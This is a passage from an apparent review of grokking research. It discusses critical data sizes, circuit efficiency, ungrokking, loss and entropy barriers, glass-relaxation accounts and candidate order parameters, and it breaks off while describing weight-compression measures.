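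Generalization can be delayed without a sharp sample-size threshold. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a small transformer to classify Yelp reviews, starting from weights ten times the usual size. On a tenth of the data, it generalized long after it had fitted the training set, yet its final performance was only about 5% lower than with all the data. Much ordinary training has neither a delay nor a sharp threshold, since training and test accuracy rise together and final accuracy falls gradually as the training set shrinks.

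### Training time near the smallest workable dataset

Power and colleagues measured how the delay depends on the amount of training data in a permutation task with 14,400 equations. When they trained on around 25% to 30% of the equations, reducing that share by one percentage point increased the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40% to 50%. The time to fit the training set generally fell as the set shrank, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Final validation accuracy remained at 100% in this range.

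Such a steep trend makes a threshold hard to locate. At 45% per point, losing five points of data multiplies the time by 6.4, and losing ten multiplies it by 41. If the trend continued all the way down, every network would eventually generalize, and the smallest workable share would depend only on the step budget. A budget ten times larger would lower that share by about six points. At a true threshold, the time would become infinite while the share was still above zero.

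Published thresholds may depend on how long the networks were trained. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 12% of the addition table modulo 113. Test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%. Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to generalize with 20% of the data, but they were trained for only 40,000 epochs.

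### Embeddings that settle into a line

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) derives a threshold from how much can be inferred about the order of the numbers from the training equations. The network learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to $p-1$. It represents each number $i$ by a trainable vector $E_i$, called its embedding, adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer.

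Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. Both must give 14, and a decoder that gives different outputs for different inputs can fit both only if

$$E_6 + E_8 = E_5 + E_9 .$$

Enough conditions of this kind force the embeddings to be evenly spaced along a line, $E_k = a + kb$. The network can then answer an unseen equation whenever its training set contains another equation with the same sum.

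To describe the motion, the theory replaces the real training loss with an effective loss,

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|P|\,\sum_k |E_k|^2}\sum_{P}\left|E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\right|^2,$$

where $P$ is the set of pairs of training equations with equal sums. The denominator stays constant during the motion, so the equations are linear and each pattern of deviation shrinks as $e^{-\mu_i t}$. Two of the rates $\mu_i$ are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line violates no condition. The next smallest, $\mu_3$, sets the time to form the line, about $1/\mu_3$. If $\mu_3$ is also zero, the embeddings can stay off the line without violating any condition, however long training lasts.

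For example, the numbers 0 to 3 form ten addition equations if order doesn't matter. Training on 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 gives two conditions, which together fix the line, and $\mu_3$ is about 1.4 in suitable units. Removing any one of these four equations drops $\mu_3$ to zero, while adding 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 to the four raises it to 2. Four equations whose answers all differ also give zero, so the outcome depends on which equations are in the training set as well as on how many.

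For $p = 10$, there are 55 different equations, and the theory predicts a transition when about 40% of them are used for training. Trained networks formed ordered embeddings above roughly the same share. On average, $\mu_3$ rises with the amount of data, so the theory correctly predicts a shorter delay, but the measured times match its predictions only qualitatively. The paper suggests this is because the theory leaves out the time the decoder needs to learn.

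This threshold involves no barrier. With the overall size of the embeddings fixed, the effective loss pulls them toward satisfying every condition at once, and the data determine whether any extra direction remains free. The delay arises separately, because the decoder can fit the training set before the embeddings are organized. In a transformer learning modular addition, strong dropout in the decoder cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

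The paper also maps four "phases" of learning by varying learning rates and weight decay. It separates grokking from permanent memorization by whether validation accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps, so that boundary depends partly on the time limit.

### When memorizing costs more than generalizing

Varma and colleagues derive a threshold from weight decay instead. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high output scores with small weights. As in the free-energy argument for a threshold, the penalty for memorizing grows with every added equation, while the penalty for the general circuit stays the same. At a critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient, and above it weight decay favours the general circuit. Stronger weight decay increases both penalties without changing which circuit is more efficient, so it should affect the speed of training but not the critical size.

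Their simplest simulation separates the threshold from the delay. It replaces the circuits with two fixed lookup tables and trains only their strengths, $w_G$ for the general table and $w_M$ for the memorizing one. When the general table needed half as much weight norm as the memorizing one but had much slower initial growth, it began to grow significantly only around step 2,500, and the model grokked. When it needed twice as much, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss. In this model, the final state depends on how much weight norm each table needs relative to the other, and the delay depends on their relative growth rates.

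The same model also shows why a critical dataset size need not be a first-order transition. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$. If the general and memorizing tables need norms $P_G$ and $P_M$ at unit strength, the weight-decay penalty is proportional to

$$P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}.$$

The training loss depends only on the total strength $w_G+w_M$, so weight decay decides how to divide it. For $\kappa$ below 2, the cheapest division is

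$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)},$$

which passes smoothly through 1 as the costs become equal. In the simulation, $\kappa = 1.2$, so a twofold difference in cost gives an eightfold difference in strength. For $\kappa$ above 2, a mixture can cost more than either pure state. The favoured state then switches abruptly, with a barrier in between. Varma and colleagues prove that pure and mixed outcomes are both possible, but their theory doesn't predict which one a real network will reach.

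### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Experiments tested the account with transformers on addition modulo 113. Some networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize. Others trained on large shares of the correct addition table until more than 95% of their output came from the general algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same output score. The general networks did not, although the size of the weights they needed varied considerably between random seeds.

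The theory also predicts that a network can lose its general solution if the training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full table, then continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which the researchers call ungrokking. The curves of final accuracy against dataset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Since weight decay strongly affects the delay, this is good evidence that different factors control the threshold and the delay.

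The underlying change may be continuous even though the drop in accuracy looks sharp. Among ungrokked networks with the same weight norm, final accuracy depended smoothly on dataset size. The ratio between general and memorized output scores also changed smoothly, over six orders of magnitude. These results fit a gradual reallocation of weight better than a complete switch.

Near the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the output and give intermediate accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs, with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 equations. At least six runs ended in this state, and an example in the paper reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The result resembles Rubin and colleagues' mixed phase, but it describes the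 whole network's output and doesn't establish that individual neurons fall into two groups.

The amount of data needed also depended on the starting point. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 equations, while networks that had already generalized retained that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. They expect that many of the partly generalized runs would have generalized fully with more time. Either hysteresis at a first-order transition or unfinished training would produce such a gap. Longer training should close the gap if slow learning caused it, so a gap that persisted would favour hysteresis, with networks trained from scratch trapped before they fully generalize.

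Varma and colleagues consider reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since networks can grok without it. They speculate that gradient descent favors efficient circuits even without weight decay.

### Later measurements of the critical size

Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the smallest number of examples with which a model reaches a chosen accuracy. Any curve that rises past that accuracy has such a point, so its existence alone doesn't establish a phase transition. On modular addition, the change was steep. Their transformer took about 3,500 steps to generalize near the critical size, but only about 500 with more data, roughly as long as it took to memorize the training data. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy rose more gradually, from about 67% below the critical size to about 80% above it.

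Larger models needed more data to generalize on the film reviews, but *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger models needed less on modular addition. The effect of model size on the threshold therefore seems to depend on the task or the training setup.

Model size can also switch the delay on and off while the dataset stays the same. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on half of the division table for various primes. To estimate memorization time separately, they trained the same models on equally large sets of random labels. This time was close to

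$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1f}$$

epochs, where $f$ is the share of the model's storage capacity that the dataset would fill. Filling half the capacity took about 3,100 epochs and filling a tenth took 37. Small models generalized before they could have memorized the data, so they showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize. A consistent delay appeared only in larger models, near the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing, though with a systematic offset.

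From these trends, Song and Ye predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tested had a delay in all ten runs. These networks still trained on half the data, so they were no closer to generalizing on less data.

*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) links the amount of data to the delay more directly. It proves that a learner with fixed features needs a constant fraction of the addition table. Under Tian's bound for learned features, that fraction can shrink as the modulus grows. When the amount of data falls between these two requirements, a network that starts with lazy learning has to move to rich learning before it generalizes, as Kumar and colleagues describe. This would explain why Nanda and colleagues saw a delay only when training on intermediate shares of the data. *Why Do You Grok?* also reports that changing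 the scale of the initial weights removed the delay, but the networks then took longer to generalize overall.

The threshold may depend on the training procedure as well as the task. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) claims to accelerate grokking with less data than the usual critical amount.

### Three laws for the delay

Equilibrium theories such as Rubin and colleagues' do not include training time, so they cannot predict the delay. A drift theory does include it, but needs a further argument, such as circuit efficiency, to explain why the drift ends in a general solution only when there is enough data. A theory of both the threshold and the delay has to predict how the delay changes as the sample size $n$ approaches the threshold $n_c$ from above.

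The delay could follow a power law, $T \propto (n-n_c)^{-z}$, if the pull toward the general solution weakens to zero at the threshold. Levi and colleagues' linear model behaves roughly this way, because its slowest rate falls to zero as the number of inputs approaches the number of examples. Beck and colleagues describe the resulting divergence as logarithmic, but the formula also divides by a squared factor, which makes it grow much faster than a logarithm. Training could slow similarly under a drift theory if the general solution's advantage over the other solution drives the motion, since that advantage disappears at the critical size.

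With a barrier, the waiting time instead grows exponentially with the barrier's height. In a finite system, the barrier at $n_c$ is finite, so the wait is also finite, and more data shorten it by lowering the barrier. In the six-power landscape with $N = 200$, the exponential factor falls from seven trillion at the transition to about 820 at $r = 0.5$. Ersoy and Wiesner predict that the logarithm of the escape time is proportional to batch size divided by learning rate, and propose testing this on standard grokking tasks.

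In *How to explain grokking*, Kozyrev (2025) proposes an exponential law based on an entropy barrier. The network moves at random among solutions that fit the data until it finds a region that generalizes. If every added example removes the same fraction of the solutions, the wait falls exponentially with dataset size. To match Power and colleagues' permutation results, each equation would have to remove about 0.26% of the solutions. But the argument gives a finite wait at every dataset size, so it explains the delay without a threshold. Kozyrev also argues that grokking should take the square of the memorization time, as in the division run, which took 1,000 steps to memorize and 1,000,000 to generalize. That conflicts with the permutation results, where less data lengthened the wait for generalization but generally shortened memorization.

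On the fixed weight-decay clock, the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) measured exponents of 1.26 ± 0.21 for weight decay and 1.02 ± 0.08 for learning rate; the predicted value is 1 for both. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also found that the delay was nearly linear in $1/\lambda$. However, successive cuts in the learning rate lengthened the delay by factors of 2.1 to 6.8, when each should have roughly doubled it. At least one of these cuts was larger than a halving.

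The time the weight norm takes to fall cannot be the only cause of delayed generalization. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the norm constant during training and still observed a delay. This delay grew exponentially with the chosen norm, by a factor of about 9.5 between 85% and 115% of the critical value.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues claim that weight norms explain how dataset size affects the grokking delay, but their formula has difficulty accounting for the size of the effect. In the formula, the amount of data can affect the delay only through the logarithm of the ratio of the initial norm to the critical norm. At the rate Power and colleagues report, using five percentage points less data would make the delay 6.4 times as long. To produce that increase, a ratio of 2 would have to rise to about 85.

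Their measurements fit an exponential law more easily than a power law, but they cover a narrow range. Throughout that range, they report that learning time rises by 40% to 50% for each percentage point removed from the training share. An inverse-square law that gives 45% in the middle of the range would give about 29% at a training share of 30% and about 100% at 25%. Varma and colleagues, however, read the same curve as rising faster than exponentially, as it would if learning time diverged at a positive training share.

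## Is there a barrier between memorizing and generalizing solutions?

Explaining the delay as a first-order transition requires a barrier that traps the memorizing network, while explaining it as a slow drift does not. Ersoy and Wiesner report escapes over such a barrier in small linear networks. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for a barrier in transformers learning modular arithmetic and found none. The two groups looked for different kinds of barrier, so both could be right.

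### Loss barriers and entropy barriers

A loss barrier exists if every path out of the memorizing solution passes through a higher loss, where the loss includes any weight penalty. An entropy barrier exists if the path out need not raise the loss but is too narrow to find quickly.

Kozyrev uses a formula from chemistry that covers both. The typical wait is roughly

$$\tau \propto e^{\Delta E/T}\,\frac{V_{\text{start}}}{V_{\text{pass}}},$$

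where $\Delta E$ is the height of the loss barrier and $T$ the strength of the noise. The volumes $V_{\text{start}}$ and $V_{\text{pass}}$ measure how many parameter settings belong to the starting region and to the bottleneck.

Weaker noise lengthens the wait at a loss barrier much more than at a bottleneck. If $\Delta E$ is ten times the noise level $T$, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and halving $T$ raises it to about 485 million. A bottleneck with a thousandth of the starting volume multiplies the wait by 1,000 at either noise level, although weaker noise also slows the random walk itself. Without any noise, a network trained by gradient descent with small steps cannot cross a loss barrier, and it has no random motion to help it find a bottleneck.

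In Kozyrev's account of grokking, every solution that fits the training data has the same loss, so only the volumes of the regions of memorizing and generalizing solutions matter, but he doesn't measure them.

### Linear networks that start in a trap

Ersoy and Wiesner describe a loss barrier created by weight decay. Their network multiplies its input by three weight matrices, with no activation function, and has 170 parameters. The task has two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. The network's rank is the number of features it has learned.

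Suppose the network represents a feature of strength $c$ with strength $a$. If the three layers contribute equally, each supplies a factor of $a^{1/3}$, so their squared weights add up to $3a^{2/3}$. With regularization strength $\beta$, the loss for that feature is

$$\ell(a) = \tfrac12(a-c)^2 + \tfrac{3\beta}{2}\,a^{2/3}.$$

Near $a = 0$ the penalty grows as $a^{2/3}$, much faster than the benefit of learning the feature, which grows as $a$. The unlearned state is therefore a local minimum no matter how weak the regularization is. If $\beta$ is not too large, there is another minimum where the network has learned the feature. With only two weight matrices, the penalty would be proportional to $a$ and there would be no barrier.

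To trap networks at rank 1, Ersoy and Wiesner trained them with $\beta = 0.361$, just strong enough to remove the weaker feature. They then lowered $\beta$ to 0.32 and continued training with random batches of 64 examples. The networks stayed at rank 1 for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the second feature. Networks that started with neither feature took more than 7,000 epochs to learn one and more than 10,000 to learn both. The same network learned both in about ten epochs when it started from ordinary random weights.

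Ersoy and Wiesner predict that the logarithm of the escape time rises linearly with batch size divided by learning rate. They tested this by measuring escape times at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, averaging over 50 random seeds at each. A straight line fitted the results with $R^2 = 0.991$. If escape time instead followed a power law in the learning rate, including the inverse relation expected from a simple drift, the same fit would give an $R^2$ of only about 0.91. The results therefore favour an exponential, although there are only five points and the batch size was always 64.

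A power law is a serious alternative. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes a theoretical result for squared-error loss in which escape depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier. The review attributes the resulting power law to noise that changes with the loss. Ersoy and Wiesner reply that this correction does not change their straight line near the trapped state, where the loss is approximately quadratic.

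### The barrier height does not add up

For $c = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.32$, the paper reports that the barrier peaks at $a = 0.41$ with a height of 0.003, but neither version of its loss gives these values. The main text omits the factor of 3 in the penalty, which puts the peak at $a = 0.0024$ with a height of 0.001. The appendix includes the factor, which puts the peak at $a \approx 0.093$ with a height of about 0.028. Only the appendix version agrees with the paper's condition for a minimum and with its measured thresholds of 0.36 and 0.42.

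The barrier estimated from the escape times is 0.15 ± 0.05, about 50 times the published height but only about five times the corrected one. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the many directions around the escape path in a space of 170 dimensions. But these directions affect the volume factor in the waiting-time formula, which doesn't depend on noise. They can therefore shift the fitted line up or down but cannot change its slope, which determines the barrier estimate. A simpler explanation would be an error in converting learning rate to temperature. If the conversion overstated the noise along the escape route by a factor of five, the fitted barrier would be five times too high.

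The corrected loss also changes which state is favoured. The rank-1 state, which lacks the weaker feature, and the rank-2 state, which includes it, have equal loss at $\beta = (0.8/2)^{4/3} \approx 0.295$. At $\beta = 0.32$ the rank-1 state has the lower loss, so the networks escaped from the favoured state into a metastable one, the reverse of what the paper describes. A figure caption gives $\beta$ as 0.03 instead of 0.32. At 0.03 the rank-2 state would be favoured, but the barrier would be only about 0.00002.

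Another theoretical result makes the escapes harder to explain. *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_{2}$-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) proves that stochastic gradient descent can jump from a higher rank to a lower one in regularized deep linear networks, but has zero probability of jumping back. This is probably because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layers, so as the weights for an unlearned feature approach zero, the noise acting on them fades faster than the pull of weight decay. Ersoy and Wiesner cite this work without discussing it, although their networks move from a lower rank to a higher one. This conflict needs an explanation, though the theorem's conditions may not hold in their experiments.

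### From trapped features to grokking

Even if the barrier is real, these escapes differ from grokking in important ways. The networks were trapped only because the researchers put them in that state, whereas a grokking network reaches its memorizing state from random weights. The linear network also cannot memorize arbitrary labels. In the main runs it had ample data, and there was no large gap between training and test error.

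Ersoy and Wiesner produced such a gap in a separate run with 25 training examples and $\beta = 0.0025$, again starting at rank 1. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply when the network learned the second feature. They conclude that delayed generalization doesn't require a memorizing solution.

This run is weak evidence for noise-driven escape. The stated batch size of 64 is larger than the training set, so unless the batches repeated examples, every step used all the data and there was no sampling noise. The barrier for a feature of strength 0.8 would also be tiny, about 0.00000001. The network may have started with very small weights for the second feature, which would grow slowly at first even without a barrier.

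Ersoy and Wiesner's theory also differs from ordinary grokking in the effect of regularization. In the theory, stronger regularization raises the barrier and should lengthen the delay, but in ordinary grokking, stronger weight decay usually shortens it, as the weight-decay clock predicts. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports that the time to grok modular addition fell from about 12,700 to 2,100 steps as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 1. At a weight decay of 2, however, only three of ten networks grokked, after about 43,700 steps on average. A barrier created by regularization would fit this last result better than the earlier ones, so it may be worth looking for trapping in networks trained with excessive weight decay.

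Ersoy and Wiesner expect the mechanism to extend to nonlinear networks because these also have first-order transitions as regularization varies, but they haven't measured escape times in such networks. Their theory predicts up to one stage of generalization for each learnable feature, and longer delays in deeper networks.

### Counting the states of a transformer

Zhang and colleagues studied networks that memorize their training data. They trained one-layer transformers on half of the 4,489 equations for each of three operations modulo 67. The networks grokked $x+y$ and, after a longer delay, $x^2+y$, but never generalized on $x^3+xy^2+y$.

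To look for an entropy barrier, they estimated the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Ordinary sampling would almost always land in the most common combinations, so they used Wang-Landau molecular dynamics. This method moves the weights like particles and keeps a running estimate $S$ of the logarithm of the volume in each cell of a grid of these combinations. Whenever the weights visit a cell, the method raises the estimate there and pushes the weights toward cells with lower estimates. Once the estimates are accurate, it visits all cells about equally often, and differences in $S$ give the relative volumes.

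The calculation for $x+y$ took 60 million sampling steps, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours. Limits on the size of the weights kept the total volume finite. The sampler used test accuracy to guide the weights, which is legitimate for mapping the states but would not be in a training method.

For both operations that the networks learned, the map showed no dip in volume between low and high test accuracy at low training loss. At a given low loss, generalizing solutions occupied more volume than memorizing ones. Networks trained normally with AdamW nevertheless spent a long time in the rarer memorizing states. For the third operation, even the most common low-loss states reached only about 20% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing.

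Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking crosses no free-energy barrier and is not a first-order transition. They compare it to the slow relaxation of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly gets stuck in a disordered arrangement, then moves slowly toward a more stable one. In a network, rapid fitting of the training set corresponds to fast cooling, and the small gradients that remain slow further movement.

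As a check, *Is Grokking a First-Order Phase Transition?* fixed the weight norm at 30, which largely removes grokking. With the norm fixed, training stayed close to the most common states throughout, and the sampler could not reach strongly memorizing states.

### What the entropy map can miss

The map is good evidence that states with intermediate accuracy are not scarce, but it doesn't show that they are connected. Networks with 50% accuracy, for example, could be plentiful but hard to reach from the memorizing solution. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that low-loss solutions form one connected set. That makes a barrier less likely, but the connecting paths could still be narrow.

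The map also leaves out the weight penalty, because it sorts states by training loss alone. In Ersoy and Wiesner's network, the barrier exists only because of that penalty. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), the loss falls steadily as the network begins to learn a feature. An entropy map of this kind would therefore not show their barrier.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that test accuracy in the most common states changes continuously with training loss, whereas a first-order transition should produce a jump. But they treat training loss as the system's energy, and a mixed phase can make a first-order transition look continuous when plotted against energy. Similarly, the average density in the closed vessel of vapour changes gradually with volume.

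The result also doesn't directly test Rubin and colleagues' theory, in which the barriers belong to individual neurons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies use different networks and data. Rubin and colleagues last revised their paper in May 2024, before this criticism appeared, so it contains no reply. Ersoy and Wiesner mention the criticism but don't examine the entropy map.

### General solutions with large weights

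Zhang and colleagues also turned their sampling method into an optimizer called WanD. It estimates volume as a function of training loss alone, so the basic version doesn't need test data. It moves toward loss levels it has visited less often, with an added bias toward low loss, and adds random jitter to the weights.

On $x+y$, WanD and AdamW both needed about 2,000 steps to generalize, but WanD removed the delay between memorizing and generalizing, with training and test accuracy rising nearly together. The weight norm rose to about 175, almost six times the fixed norm that Zhang and colleagues had used to suppress grokking. This agrees with Prieto and colleagues' finding that networks can generalize while their norm rises. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), the weight norm also kept growing as networks grokked without weight decay, although their test performance eventually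 collapsed.

WanD's success doesn't rule out a barrier, because its jitter could carry a network over one. In another experiment, on $x^2+y$, a mixture of WanD and AdamW generalized nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone, but this wasn't a fair test of training speed because the mixture used test accuracy to set the balance between the two optimizers. Zhang and colleagues describe WanD as a proof of concept that is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalization.

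### Slow motion in a grokking network

The glass account also makes claims about how a network moves. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these claims in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*. They trained transformers on 70% of the table for $x^2+y$ modulo 67, using all the training data at every step and no dropout. The networks took about 3,000 epochs to generalize.

During the first 100 epochs, the distance the weights moved in a 20-epoch window fell from about 1 to 0.01, and by the end of training it was close to 0.0001. Chan and colleagues also copied networks at different points in training and added slight noise to each copy. Copies made at the start of training diverged, but copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for a long time. They compare this to ageing in glass, where a material responds more slowly the longer it has been relaxing.

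They then measured how straight the weights' path was. After memorization, it became almost straight, and even noisy copies followed nearly the same route. This looks more like a drift than a wait for a random escape. A drift that gradually slows would also make later copies diverge less, so the ageing effect isn't specific to glass.

Disturbing the weights helped the networks generalize sooner. Whenever the path became nearly straight, Chan and colleagues randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within a layer, rejecting swaps that raised the training loss above its initial value. Networks with these swaps and no weight decay generalized after about 650 epochs. Strong random noise also shortened the delay. Both interventions could work by helping a network cross a barrier or by speeding up its search of a region without one. Chan and colleagues rule out only a "macroscopic" barrier, one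 visible in quantities such as training loss and accuracy. There could still be many small barriers, which a glass can have without a single large one.

*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that more batch noise, from larger learning rates or smaller batches, kept networks moving between valleys for longer before they settled in one. This supports the idea that training can freeze, but it doesn't show that freezing causes grokking.

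Perfect test accuracy after grokking doesn't mean that a network has reached equilibrium. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), Zhang, Chan and colleagues compared a network trained with AdamW to one sampled from the most common states. Both had a weight norm of 30 and perfect test accuracy on $x+y$. The researchers then trained both networks to memorize 500 random examples while continuing to train on the original data. Accuracy on the original test fell to about 75% for the AdamW network but only to about 95% for the sampled one. The two networks' weights also differed greatly. The AdamW network had generalized without reaching the typical equilibrium state.

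### Tests that could settle the question

Training without noise is the most direct test of whether noise drives the escape. Gromov's networks and the transformers trained by Nanda and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues all grokked without noise, using the full training set at every step. Grokking therefore doesn't require random escape. These results are consistent with the slow drift in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, which needs no noise. But large steps can sometimes carry a network over a low barrier even without noise, so a stricter test would reduce the learning rate and check whether the number of steps before grokking grows in inverse proportion, as it should for a drift.

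Noise could still cause the delay in networks trained on small batches. Researchers could test this by varying the batch size while keeping the learning rate and weight decay fixed. If a loss barrier makes the delay 100 times longer at a batch size of 64, doubling the batch size should raise that factor to 10,000. A drift driven by weight decay should take roughly the same number of steps at either batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner varied only the learning rate, which is less informative because it also affects the speed of a drift.

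Results from other tasks suggest that noise doesn't always help. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), higher learning rates made a training plateau up to 3.6 times as long. Smaller batches made it 1.8 times as long, measured by the amount of data processed. The paper concludes that noise kept the network on the plateau, the opposite of what barrier crossing predicts. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) found that a network on a recall task needed a learning rate high enough to make progress but low enough to avoid excessive noise and instability. Grokking still needs its own batch-size test, because a plateau before learning can have a different cause from a delay after memorization.

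One could test for hysteresis by raising and then lowering the regularization strength $\beta$ on a fixed dataset. In Ersoy and Wiesner's linear network, the weaker feature should disappear at $\beta \approx 0.351$ as regularization rises. The solutions with and without the feature have equal regularized loss at $\beta \approx 0.295$, but as regularization falls past this point, the network should remain without the feature until noise carries it over the barrier. Without noise, the network should never recover the feature while any regularization remains.

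The paper does not report a hysteresis loop. Its appendix describes one sweep, calling it increasing at first and decreasing later, although the measured thresholds match the values expected for an increasing sweep. A two-way sweep in a grokking transformer would also have to be run at several speeds, because unfinished training can look like hysteresis.

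## Which internal measures jump and which change smoothly

Whether grokking looks like a first-order transition depends partly on which measure researchers choose as the order parameter. Some internal measures of a grokking network change abruptly, some change gradually, and some begin to change thousands of steps before test accuracy does.

### What an order parameter has to do

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) loosely defines an order parameter as a single number, computed from a network's parameters, that is small in one regime and large in another. This definition alone would also cover smooth crossovers, such as the change in $m$ from small to large in the tilted four-power landscape. The book therefore also requires the change to sharpen as the width, the data or the compute grows. It recommends using a statistic other than the performance metric being explained.

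Rubin and colleagues expect sharpening because an order parameter is usually a sum of many variables, so its random variation shrinks as the system grows. Their order parameter is the overlap of one neuron with the teacher. This is a sum over $d$ input weights, so adding neurons only provides more samples of the overlap.

A good order parameter for grokking should describe the network's internal state, take distinct values in the two phases, and change more sharply in larger systems.

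Test accuracy is a poor guide to a network's internal state, although it takes distinct values, near chance and near 100%, and its rise may well sharpen with size. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, it stayed flat while the general circuit grew. The two networks in *The Grokked Illusion* had perfect test accuracy but very different weights. Bi and colleagues rule out both test accuracy and test loss as order parameters because these measure only the outputs.

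### How averaging hides a jump or creates one

When neurons specialize abruptly but at different times, a measure averaged over them can change smoothly. Averaging over training runs has the same effect. If a measure drops abruptly at a different time in each of six runs, its mean falls in six small steps, and with 100 runs the mean looks smooth.

Averaging over time can also blur a jump. Bi and colleagues average their measure over the last 40 logged checkpoints, which are 25 steps apart, to describe the settled state at the end of training. The same average applied during the transition would spread a jump over 1,000 steps.

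Sparse logging has the opposite effect. Cullen and colleagues saved one checkpoint every 100 epochs, so a smooth change that takes 60 epochs can look instantaneous in their runs. Averaging a measure separately before and after the transition also turns a steady slope into two distinct values.

### Synergy between neurons

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measure how much neurons convey together that they do not convey separately. They use the O-information of $n$ variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$,

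$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{\setminus j})\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy (the average uncertainty, in bits) and $Z_{\setminus j}$ contains every variable except $Z_j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does.

Three copies of one random bit have a total entropy of 1 bit, which gives $\Omega = 1 + 3(1-1) = 1$. If instead two bits are random and independent, and the third is 1 only when they differ, then any two of the three are independent but together determine the third. The total entropy is then 2 bits, and $\Omega = 2 + 3(1-2) = -1$.

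Clauw and colleagues trained a network with 250 hidden ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the addition table, full-batch training and five random seeds. They merged neurons with similar activations into ten groups and computed the O-information of every combination of groups. They used the highest value as the network's redundancy and the lowest, with its sign reversed, as its synergy.

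With a weight decay of 0.1, they describe five stages. In the first, redundancy is high and synergy is low. In the second, synergy rises quickly, redundancy falls, and the test loss peaks, as it did just before grokking in Gromov's networks. Both synergy and redundancy fall in the third stage and rise again in the fourth, before the network generalizes. In the fifth, synergy falls while redundancy and test accuracy rise. With a weight decay of 2, synergy has no temporary fall, and a single, larger peak leads directly to generalization.

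The order of events does not establish the phase transition in the paper's title. Synergy starts low, peaks, and falls again as accuracy rises, so a given value does not identify a phase. The peak looks more like the increased fluctuations near a transition than like an order parameter. Clauw and colleagues also tested only one width, and they rescaled synergy and redundancy to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the changes are.

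Another difficulty is that the entropy estimate assumes the variables are jointly normal once each has been rescaled to a normal distribution. Pairwise correlations fully determine the dependence between jointly normal variables, so the method would miss the synergy in the three-bit example. This limits the claim that synergy detects interactions that pairwise measures cannot.

To test for causation, Clauw and colleagues extracted the neurons with the highest synergy and trained them alone. At a weight decay of 2, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs than the full one. But the neurons left out did not perform very differently, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

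### The compressed size of the weights

A network that has found a rule should take fewer bits to describe than one that stores a table. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measure this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* by compressing the weights. The length of the shortest possible description can't be computed, but the size of any compressed file is an upper limit on it.

Ordinary file compression works badly because the weights contain a lot of leftover randomness. When DeMoss and colleagues applied the program bzip2 directly, the file size stayed almost flat throughout training. They therefore simplify the weights first, in two ways. They round the weights to multiples of a spacing $\Delta$, and they replace weight matrices with approximations of lower rank, which keep only the strongest patterns. An automatic search picks the settings that give the smallest file, provided that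 the simplified weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\big|L(\hat\theta) - L(\theta)\big| < \epsilon$$

on the loss. This produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than direct compression.

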